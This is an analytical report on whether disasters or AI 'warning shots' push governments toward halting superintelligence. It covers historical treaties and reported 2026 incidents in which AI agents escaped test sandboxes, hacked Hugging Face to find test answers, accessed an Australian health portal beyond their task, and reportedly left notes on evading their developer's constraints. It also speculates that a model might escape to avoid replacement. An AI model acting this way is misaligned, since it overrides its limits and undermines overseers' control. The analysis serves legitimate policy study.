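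At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but failed to agree because Reagan would not accept limits on his planned missile defence. He regarded it as a shield, while Gorbachev feared it would let the United States strike first. Fourteen months later they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Both had feared nuclear war before they met, so the change was that each now better understood what the other feared. That fits the trust game, where fear of disaster alone isn't enough to make the players cooperate.

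### Accidents, the ozone hole and COVID-19

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes an extreme future danger vivid to policymakers and the public. Two nuclear accidents seven years apart had very different effects abroad.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released very little radiation and caused no immediate deaths, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators tightened their rules, and the industry set up an institute whose members inspected each other's plants. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own procedures, but the accident had exposed American failings that the United States could fix on its own, and no treaty followed.

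The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 spread contamination across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, countries had negotiated two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the Soviet Union already belonged to. Drafting them through a new organisation would probably have taken years.

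Governments adopted the conventions impressively quickly, but had to sacrifice little. One obliges countries to report accidents that could affect their neighbours, and the other covers emergency help. Neither limits the reactors a country can build. The Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, led to a non-binding action plan.

The Montreal Protocol went much further, because it made countries phase out chemicals that whole industries used. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that these chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers lobbied successfully against regulation for about a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments adopted the protocol. Countries have since phased out 98 per cent of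 the substances it covers, compared with 1990 levels.

By then the UN's environment agency had started negotiations. The chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes, so it came to support a treaty. Secretary of State George Shultz found the science convincing and argued for strict terms inside an administration that generally disliked regulation.

The political scientist John Kingdon's account of policymaking fits this history well. He described three streams that usually run separately. In one, people recognise a problem. In another, experts develop solutions, often years before anyone asks for them. The third is politics, including the public mood and who holds office. When the three meet, a policy window opens briefly, and determined people whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs can push a solution through. Shultz was one of them, as was Mostafa Tolba, the head of the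 UN agency, who brokered the compromises between governments.

Five conditions seem to make it more likely that a crisis will lead to an international agreement:

- An institution with technical expertise can bring governments together.
- The cause is clear.
- The harm crosses borders.
- Governments' political interests are aligned.
- A workable solution is ready.

Three Mile Island did little harm abroad, whereas COVID-19 crossed borders. Even with the World Health Organization already in place, China and the United States argued about where the virus came from, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines for themselves. The resulting treaty took over three years to negotiate and has no direct enforcement authority, and the United States has not joined it.

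These conditions are a useful checklist, but they explain less than they seem to, because saying that governments agree when their interests are aligned is close to saying that they agree when they want to. The checklist also gives equal weight to a promise to report accidents and a ban on profitable chemicals, though the ban is a much better model for a moratorium. Kingdon's framework is limited too, since he based it on American domestic policy, where a president and Congress can pass a law without a rival country's consent. A joint halt to superintelligence would need policy windows to open in Washington and Beijing at the same time.

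### Sears on threats to humanity

In his doctoral dissertation, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears used securitisation theory to examine why states fail to mobilise against threats to humanity's survival. The theory studies how an issue comes to count as a matter of security. According to the theory, this happens when someone with authority declares a threat to the survival of something valued and an audience accepts that the threat justifies extraordinary measures.

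The number of deaths alone doesn't decide what people treat as a security threat. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a forum essay that applies Sears's work to AI, gives the example of a country whose power station kills ten people a year across the border through air pollution. Nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the power station, but if the same country fired a missile that killed five people, a military response would become thinkable.

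Macrosecuritisation means that people come to treat something as a security threat to all of humanity, rather than to one nation. Sears says it has failed when someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue warns of such a threat and proposes a way to survive it, but states don't do enough to remove the danger.

Nathan Sears looked at ten attempts to get the great powers to agree on extraordinary action against a danger. According to Belfield's summary in *Nathan Sears* (2023), they agreed to such action on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter, but not on international control of atomic energy, the abolition of nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss or AI. *Against Aschenbrenner* adds the ozone hole to the successes, and counts global warming and the later "climate emergency" as separate cases.

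The dissertation then closely examines atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. According to the abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears's central finding is that the success of macrosecuritisation depends on whether the great powers reach a consensus or remain rivals. Two ways of describing the danger compete, one about protecting humanity and the other about protecting the nation. He identifies three influences on which one prevails: how stable the balance of power is, how much influence interested groups have at home, and what leaders themselves believe about the threat. Macrosecuritisation fails when the great powers fear each other more than the danger they share.

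The atomic bomb is a good precedent. As it upset the balance of power, the American and Soviet governments worried more about each other than about a war that might destroy civilisation. General Leslie Groves and James Byrnes had more influence than the physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted international control of the bomb.

Belfield questions how Sears classified other cases. He doubts that the biological weapons treaty should count as a success, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. He also thinks Sears overlooked the limits on missile defences, where the great powers did cooperate. With only ten cases, reclassifying one or two matters to the overall result.

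A harder problem is that when rivals fail to cooperate, their leaders will naturally talk about national security, whether or not that talk caused the failure. Sears's theory would be most useful if someone could identify the prevailing way of thinking before the outcome was known. The theory also has to explain why Reagan and Gorbachev could agree before the Cold War ended. The most likely explanation is leaders' beliefs, the third of Sears's influences.

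In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024), Uchaev and Kvartalnov find existing explanations for the failures over nuclear weapons and climate unconvincing. They focus instead on the role of time, since anyone who warns of an existential threat is saying that humanity's future may be finite.

### Why delay makes removal harder

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears to ask why nuclear weapons still exist. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary by the same author, describes Truman as "only half persuaded" that the bomb threatened humanity and says Stalin seems never to have considered that possibility. By the time people widely recognised the threat, countries had built their defences around the bomb and would have found it hard to give up.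 This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects.

Nuclear weapons also seem to make major war less frequent, but if deterrence ever fails, the war will be far worse. The risk in any one year may be small enough that a leader can leave it to a successor. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said that nuclear war could well kill them, but most don't name it among their country's biggest problems. Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, calls deterrence a "front-loaded good" because people alive now get most of the benefit and leave much of the risk to later generations.

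According to the article, the same could happen with AI. Each new system might bring large profits and add only a little danger, so a government could always find a reason to allow one more. Leaders could then keep postponing action even though they believed the danger was real.

Rabitz is slightly more hopeful. He argues that countries find it hardest to cooperate on a new technology at first, when they are unsure about its effects and differ in their capacity to use it. Those obstacles shrink with time, but the technology also becomes harder to change or give up. If he is right, the best time to negotiate may be after the danger has become clearer but before economies and armies depend on the technology.

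Countries sometimes give up technologies they have come to depend on. Refrigerators, aerosols and factories depended on chlorofluorocarbons, but countries replaced the chemicals because substitutes existed. President Nixon could renounce biological weapons in 1969 partly because the United States still had nuclear ones. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that countries want arms control when a weapon's horribleness outweighs its military value. Narrower AI systems might partly substitute for superintelligence, but probably not for a leader who wants a decisive advantage.

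### How superintelligence differs

No disaster has shown governments the danger of superintelligence as Hiroshima showed them the danger of nuclear weapons. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* compiles extracts on the Baruch Plan that describe the destruction of two cities as a visceral example of the danger, which future technologies may not provide before governments try to control them. The lack of such an example makes governments harder to persuade, but even Hiroshima was not enough to get the Baruch Plan adopted in 1946. Hiroshima also showed that the bomb did what its owners wanted, so a government could conclude that it needed one too.

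A closer parallel to loss of control occurred inside the bomb project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility of a nuclear explosion setting fire to the atmosphere, which would have killed the builders too. His colleagues could rule this out with calculations based on physics they already understood, and the work went on, but no such calculation exists for superintelligence.

Private companies also play a larger role in AI than they did in the bomb project, which governments owned from the start. Companies now lead AI development and earn money from each advance. The ozone case shows that companies can come to support regulation, but DuPont had an alternative product to sell. An AI company that accepted a moratorium would give up the product it hoped would be worth more than all its others.

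The benefits at stake are also much larger. The Americans proposed to share peaceful atomic energy under international control, and governments could protect the ozone layer without giving up refrigerators. A halt to superintelligence, by contrast, would delay any good it might do. But as Salamon said, nobody gains if an AI escapes control, so leaders who expected that would have a stronger reason for restraint than Truman or Stalin had.

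These cases are not a random sample. They are famous and well documented, and people often choose them because they already look relevant to AI. Dangers that governments dealt with quietly, or that came to nothing, are rarely included, and the record cannot include a danger that caused human extinction. The Chernobyl conventions, the Montreal Protocol and the missile treaty also came within about fifteen months of each other, in 1986 and 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev led the superpowers. All three may have resulted from the same unusual improvement in relations, which would make them much weaker evidence that rivals can agree when relations are bad.

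## Would a serious AI incident change leaders' minds?

Many people expect governments to do little about loss of control until an AI system visibly harms someone, and then to act quickly. Politicians find it hard to restrict a profitable industry because of a hypothetical danger. After an accident, they can point to a real event, and voters will ask how they plan to respond. Even Amodei once said that much stronger regulation should depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

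Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a superintelligence to cause a warning incident, because it would not make a clumsy attempt to escape. Earlier systems might make one. Companies often retrain and replace their models, so a model with its own goals might try to escape before it was ready rather than be replaced by one that might not share those goals. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model could be excellent at hacking but bad at judging whether anyone was watching.

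### The gain-of-function precedent

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used COVID-19 to test whether governments respond well to a frightening event. In early 2021 he had urged people worried about catastrophic risks to campaign for a ban on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses deadlier or more infectious in order to study them, as practice for AI. Conditions looked favourable, because a pandemic had just killed millions of people and only a handful of researchers wanted to do the work. By October 2022, he wrote, campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". He expected governments to find AI much harder, because AI companies have far more money at stake and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

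The record has improved slightly since then. In August 2025, the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* noted that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding gain-of-function research, but that countries had barely coordinated. The response was slow and came from one country, so it is a poor precedent for a joint halt.

People who replied to Soares said he drew too much from the single case of COVID-19. One listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including the Y2K computer bug and the weapons left behind by the Soviet Union, which an American programme helped to secure. Another had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and came away thinking that officials were easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that COVID-19 tested whether campaigners could make a government do much better than usual, which he thought AI would require. He did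 not take it as proof that governments always fail.

Soares also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the name So8res (2022). Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, suggested there that governments are so inconsistent that they may fail at an easy problem and succeed at a harder one. He thought this left perhaps a 10 per cent hope that they would behave sensibly about AI. Another commenter recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that "things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants to have them". That is discouraging, because many people want superintelligence. But Sandberg's rule does not easily explain why most countries still allowed gain-of-function research, which few people wanted. Perhaps a ban also needs the support of somebody powerful who badly wants it.

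In his reply, the forecaster Eli Lifland put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75 per cent. He gave a 50 per cent chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan for using it, a 35 per cent chance that they would have enough influence to get the plan carried out, and a 5 per cent chance that the plan would then make the difference between doom and a good future. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.7 per cent. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot at under 10 per cent but expected one to have more effect, with an 80 per cent chance that society would then put more resources into safety and develop AI more cautiously. He was counting mainly on AI researchers, whom he thought easier to persuade than governments. Hubinger also hoped that warning shots would change how the big companies behaved.

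### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In 2026 a group of researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful AI proposed a framework for judging whether a warning shot would bring one about. An event would have to be:

- Likely: it has to happen at all.
- Timely: it comes while prevention is still possible.
- Visceral: it makes a strong impression on people.
- Sudden: the harm arrives over a short period, before people can get used to it.
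- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what observers had predicted, so they reconsider what they believe.
- Attributed to AI: people think AI caused it, whether or not they are right.
- Productive of backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
- Met by a ready policy: someone in a good position to promote a suitable response already has one prepared.

Criminals or a hostile state are likely to use AI in a cyberattack that cuts off power, water or fuel, because hackers have already attacked such services without it. In 2015, hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and in 2021 an attack on the Colonial Pipeline company caused fuel shortages in the south-eastern United States. AI agents have since done most of the work in at least one real hacking campaign. An AI attack on infrastructure could therefore happen while leaders still have time to coordinate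 before superintelligence is built.

The impression an AI incident made would depend mostly on how much it disrupted people's lives. The attack in Ukraine was more sophisticated than the one on Colonial Pipeline, but few people outside the security world remember it. The hackers who attacked Colonial never touched the pipeline's controls, yet drivers queued for petrol and the White House got involved.

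Surprise would be less likely, because people have heard warnings about cyberattacks for years, and if each attack is only slightly worse than the last, none may stand out. Investigators could probably tell that AI was involved, because agents work faster than human hackers and the company that runs the model may have records.

The biggest doubt is whether a cyberattack that used AI would turn people against AI. After hackers used its model Claude in a 2025 campaign, Anthropic argued that the abilities that helped them also made Claude crucial for defence. A government that accepted this argument would buy more AI. If a hostile state was responsible for the attack, the public would probably blame that state, and officials dealing with an international crisis would have little time for AI policy. The attack would also be a case of misuse, so even an angry government could pursue the hackers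 without restricting research towards superintelligence.

Other disasters would be weak as warnings for different reasons. A pandemic created with AI's help would frighten people, but scientists might never establish that AI was involved, and doctors would be using AI to fight the disease. If AI suddenly made military drones much better, generals would want to use more AI.

The framework is probably too demanding. The ozone hole caused no sudden, noticeable harm, yet governments adopted the Montreal Protocol within two and a half years of learning about it. Having a policy ready may matter more than how dramatic the event is, though the ready policy can be the wrong one. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that after the 11 September 2001 attacks, officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the occasion to do it, although Iraq was largely unconnected with the attacks.

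Even a terrible event might do little to persuade sceptics. A study that the forecasting psychologist Philip Tetlock worked on brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and looked for evidence that would change their minds. A series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the chance of catastrophe only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. The increase may be so small because they assumed that this much harm would frighten governments into acting, which would make a later catastrophe less likely.

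### Does anyone have to be hurt first?

Some people who worry about AI find it grim to hope for a disaster and think governments could act without one. They believe most people already care about survival but aren't paying attention or don't understand the situation, which can change without any deaths. Concern about AI has grown over many years, and especially quickly since the start of 2026. Job losses might also turn voters against AI before an AI escapes human control.

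The more original part of the argument is that past disasters are a bad guide to how politicians would respond to AI. Politicians could usually wait for an accident before acting, because it was unlikely to kill them. The first serious AI accident could kill everyone, so a politician who understood this would prepare in advance, as they would for a possible war or alien invasion. Supporters add that governments grasped the power of the atomic bomb before anyone had exploded one. But those governments hurried to build it, so the example is weaker evidence for coordination than supporters think.

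The argument also leaves open how politicians would come to feel that their lives were in danger. One critic replied that abstract predictions seldom change such beliefs, and that people need something visceral. It doesn't have to be real, so a vivid scenario, a video or even a game might be enough. The effect of *The Day After* on Reagan suggests that this can work, at least on someone who is already worried.

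Researchers could also stage a demonstration. If they caught an AI system trying to escape, they could use a fake environment to make the escape look successful to the system, then show officials what it did next. Some have suggested asking politicians to agree beforehand that a successful demonstration would require action. That would make it harder for them to dismiss the result, although they could still say researchers had contrived the situation.

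### The incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI tested how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, and the test was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, where they were active for about two and a half days. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the platform's investigators believe the agents inferred that it might hold the solutions to the test and looked for them there instead of solving the problems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed related to such tests.

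So the agents were apparently trying to cheat, which is a less frightening motive than wanting power. But nobody had told them to attack another company. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored them in ways its own researchers thought important.

The June break-in at the Australian health portal began when an experimental model was asked to find out how much public money the state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, a Czech report, says that when the model couldn't find the figures, it got into a private part of the Medicare statistics service and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI said the model had not reached patients' records. The company apologised on 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities about its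 first findings sooner. On 4 October the list of affected Australian bodies grew to five.

On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, another agent got out during training and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that training continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have.

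California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, compared with the 27 incidents it had made public. The higher figure comes from the company and doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. As far as these accounts show, the incidents were not loss of control in the strict sense.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in work as a warning?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" in August. The break-in easily met some of the eight conditions. It happened before anyone had built superintelligence, and nobody could plausibly deny AI's part in it, because OpenAI said within days that its models were responsible. It also surprised people who knew the field well. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said it "felt very weird and unprecedented", as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports.

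It made a weaker impression on everyone else. It caused no deaths or fuel shortages, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face. The facts also came out in instalments between July and November, which kept the subject in the news but gave people time to get used to it. That coverage proved Yudkowsky and Soares wrong, at least for 2026. They had predicted in 2025 that when AIs tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news".

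The break-in caused some backlash, but not all of it was against AI. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. SMARTmania reports that Hugging Face concluded that companies should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines. Meanwhile, OpenAI's finance chief was advising companies to stick to Western models for cybersecurity, which turned the conversation back to rivalry with China.

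Agreed warning levels would not have settled how serious the incident was, because an official who wanted to play it down and one who wanted to act could both have cited the same scale. On the Institute for Security and Technology's scale, Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, and this incident began as a test. But the signs of Level 4 include three or more kinds of worrying behaviour in a single case. The agents arguably showed two, acquiring resources without permission and pursuing the wrong goal. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reports a claim by a group of state attorneys general that the agents also left notes telling future versions how to "free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints". If that is accurate, it looks like a third, an attempt to evade oversight.

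### Investigations and lawsuits

American states were among the first to respond. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. The attorneys general mostly objected to how loosely the company had run its test, a security complaint. But they were also alarmed by the notes to future versions, which bear directly on loss of control.

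Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, as Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. He called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk, according to Kapko (2026) in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. Senators from both parties sent the company questions, which ABC News took as a sign of growing concern in Washington that AI programs could escape human control (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026).

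This is the best evidence that the incident made politicians think about loss of control as well as hacking, but it is weaker evidence that the incident changed anyone's mind. Hawley was already worried when the incident gave him a reason to investigate. He had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which defines a "loss-of-control scenario", ten months before the break-in.

California went further. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena in October and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance. Bonta objected that accounts of the attack had "evoked science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems", and instead blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. His office's complaint nevertheless relies on OpenAI's admission that it "lost control" of its agents.

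Bonta may believe the company is at fault. He also has a legal reason to say so, because a court can hold a company responsible for carelessness but can't punish a machine. His suit uses laws that existed long before anyone worried about AI agents, as one would expect if officials mostly respond to a crisis with the remedies they already have.

The suit could still reduce the danger. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) says that the state wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. An injunction against unsafe testing would matter much more because it could prevent a worse escape, whatever the judge thought about superintelligence. But no court has ruled on the allegations, and an order against one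 company would not bind its competitors, let alone those in China.

OpenAI complained that the suit singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. That is a reasonable argument for industry-wide rules, but the agreement major companies have signed with the White House since the incidents is not binding.

### Companies moved faster than governments

OpenAI changed its behaviour before any court or legislature required it to. It isolated its tests more thoroughly, restricted its agents' access to the internet and increased monitoring. By early October it had also paused tool-use training and testing for its most capable models until stricter safeguards were ready. For Australia, it was setting up a group of independent local experts to recommend, by the end of the year, better ways to report incidents and protect government systems.

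This fits the hope that Hubinger and Larsen expressed in 2022. Pausing is a real sacrifice for a company in a race, and this pause addressed the agents' behaviour as well as their victims' security. But OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and a company that pauses alone has the same reason to worry about its rivals as a country that does so.

National leaders showed much less sign of having changed their minds. More than two months after the break-in began, Trump mocked the idea that AI could kill everyone. That same week, Washington and Beijing announced a channel for AI incidents. The summer's events may have contributed to that decision, but a government could want such a channel because it feared hackers rather than loss of control.

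### Officials play out a crisis

Simulated crises are another way to see how officials might react to a worse incident. RAND has run hundreds, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. RAND's researchers expect American policy on advanced AI to develop mostly through crises and specific incidents, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for governments to legislate for in advance.

Many of the exercises concern dangers other than loss of control. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten sessions in which 119 people, including senior officials, faced a simulated pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. In another *Infinite Potential* report, on an exercise about a race to AGI, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive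 response. This supports the worry that belief in powerful AI can make officials less cautious.

In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on exercises they ran with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 people played cabinet ministers whose government had funded an AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The ministers spent time arguing about whether this was a national crisis, because nobody had set a threshold beforehand. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The ministers also depended on that developer for information about how dangerous its model was. A government facing a loss of control could have all of these problems, and admitting the mistake would be harder in a country that had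 staked its economy on AI.

The exercise closest to the subject is the Robot Insurgency scenario, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran four times, beginning in the spring of 2025 (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). The 50 participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former American officials, 11 of whom took part in the same session, and the rest were analysts.

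In the story, they first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. A week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

Their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. They thought doing both would be very hard, so a wrong guess in the first few days could ruin the chance of cooperation. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening infrastructure defences.

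Participants doubted that the United States could cope with a rogue AI. They said it had no detailed plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down, and that most of the people who understood AI well enough to help worked for private companies. They most wanted faster analysis of AI systems and attacks, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan. These would help after an escape but wouldn't stop companies from later building a more powerful AI.

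A two-hour game is limited evidence of what a president would do, and this one removed the hardest problem because the players knew for certain that AI was to blame. Real officials might argue for weeks about whether it was. The players were also all on the American side. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to believe the American government's claim that an AI was behind the attack, and they might well suspect that the AI was American.

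## What do American leaders believe now?

In RAND's exercise, officials who knew that a rogue AI was attacking the country wanted to work with China to stop it. Real American leaders have not faced such a clear threat, and they disagree about whether such an attack could happen. President Trump has called an AI takeover a hoax, while members of Congress from both parties have described it as a serious threat, and a few want to ban superintelligence. By early December 2026, Trump was saying he would accept some safety rules, but it is much less certain that he had become more worried about a takeover.

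### From "takes over the human race" to "hoax"

Trump used to speak about AI more cautiously. In June 2024, as a candidate, he told the podcaster Logan Paul that some people say AI "takes over the human race", and that "we have to watch it". *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, cites the remark as a sign that politicians are starting to recognise the danger. The remark does refer to loss of control, but Trump was repeating what other people said, so it shows only that he had heard of the danger, the first of the five stages.

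Trump had to take a clearer position in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower AI development and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Trump's first response was fairly mild. He told reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising the subject, but also that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

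On Monday 14 September Trump was much harsher. He posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026) quotes another post in which he mocked the idea that robots would be "marching into our cities". A week later he still insisted that robots would not attack people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). Amodei's warning, however, was about software spreading through computer networks.

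In these statements Trump names loss of control and rejects it, which puts him at the first stage, as his United Nations speech did. But even on 14 September, he told a technology conference in Los Angeles by phone that "we have to be a little bit careful", though he said this didn't mean stopping an industry, according to CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax': President Trump Pushes Back Against AI Alarmism*. In his posts, he wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and claimed that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. These posts suggest he thought AI becomes dangerous when the people running a company misbehave, and that being careful means having a tough president who can make them stop.

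On 29 September a reporter asked Trump who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. He replied "It's not AI, it's SI" and talked about the new name, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). When another reporter asked what a bad actor could do with the technology, he began by describing medical discoveries. Neither answer suggests that the summer's incidents troubled him, though he may just have preferred to talk about good news.

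### "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump sounded more open to AI guardrails after the midterm elections of 3 November, in which the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Three days later, he told Ross Douthat on CBS's *60 Minutes* that he would work with Democrats on AI safety. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he did not make clear how far he would go.

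Douthat also reminded Trump that some company heads put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 per cent. He asked whether Trump thought that racing China made the risk worth taking, or that the risk wasn't real. Trump answered that it was "not nearly as real" as people say, according to Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026).

A leader who thinks the risk is real but worth taking might change course if China reliably agreed to stop as well, but one who thinks the risk is barely real has little reason to want even a reliable agreement. Trump's answer was closer to the second view.

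"Not nearly as real" is still a change from "hoax", because it allows for some risk. But when Trump explained how the risk "can be managed", he told a story about a person. He said that somebody had reported the head of a big AI company for "doing something bad with AI", that the Justice Department told the executive to "get ready to go to jail", and that the executive then "totally changed everything".

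Nobody has publicly confirmed this story, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*. Even if it is true, Trump was looking for a human culprit, as the research on threat perception would predict. The threat of prison could frighten a person, but it would do nothing to an AI system that had escaped its makers' control.

On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reports that he called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that he did not specify. "We have to watch it. We have to be careful," he added. This caution is not new, since he told Logan Paul nearly the same thing in 2024.

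Trump went further when he talked to Fox News after the summit. He said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but not if the rules would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", as Frudd (2026) reported for the Epoch Times. Taken literally, this is the closest he has come to the fifth stage, because he was talking about limits shared with a rival. But he did not say which danger the rules would address, and the only limit officials described was to keep humans involved in military decisions.

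At the White House that Friday, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". This was his September slogan, "whoever wins AI, wins", with only the name changed. He kept it after the incidents, the election and two meetings with Xi.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the administration's reasoning to CNBC on 20 November: "We must stay ahead." He blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The danger he described is real, but it is misuse by foreigners. For someone worried about losing control of American systems, building more powerful ones would be part of the problem.

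Vice President JD Vance has expressed more concern than either of them, though not on the president's behalf. In May 2025 he told Douthat in a New York Times interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control and may kill everyone, and that he was worried about the subject. Asked whether the United States might have to pause, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A leader who gives that answer is thinking about a trust game, and he most needs good evidence about China.

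### What the administration has done

Most of the administration's actions on AI deal with China or, like the June order on AI security, with hacking and theft. The government restricts sales of advanced chips to China to keep America's technological lead, but VOA notes that it has licensed some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors. So the government has sometimes put trade ahead of even its competition with China.

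In June 2026 the government also suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Business Standard mentions a temporary ban on one of the company's advanced models and a Pentagon attempt to label Anthropic a security risk. A ban on foreign users makes sense if officials are worried about who uses a model, but it would do little about loss of control, because a system that might escape is just as dangerous when Americans are using it. The suspension still shows that this government is willing to interfere with a leading company's product when it sees a threat to national security.

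The Trump administration has been less willing to let the states regulate. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his adviser David Sacks to prepare a single federal law to replace them. Lautier writes in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* that Trump accepts guardrails only when they haven't been written yet.

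The White House accord of 29 September comes closer to addressing loss of control. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed to monitor what their models can do, hire outside auditors and have an independent committee of the board check the results. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised this way of working with companies instead of regulating them. When a reporter asked whether the accord was binding, Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no consequences for a company that breaks it.

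Officials and companies agreed on dates when they met on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for monitoring the alignment of its models, so that they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".
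- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls in place, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

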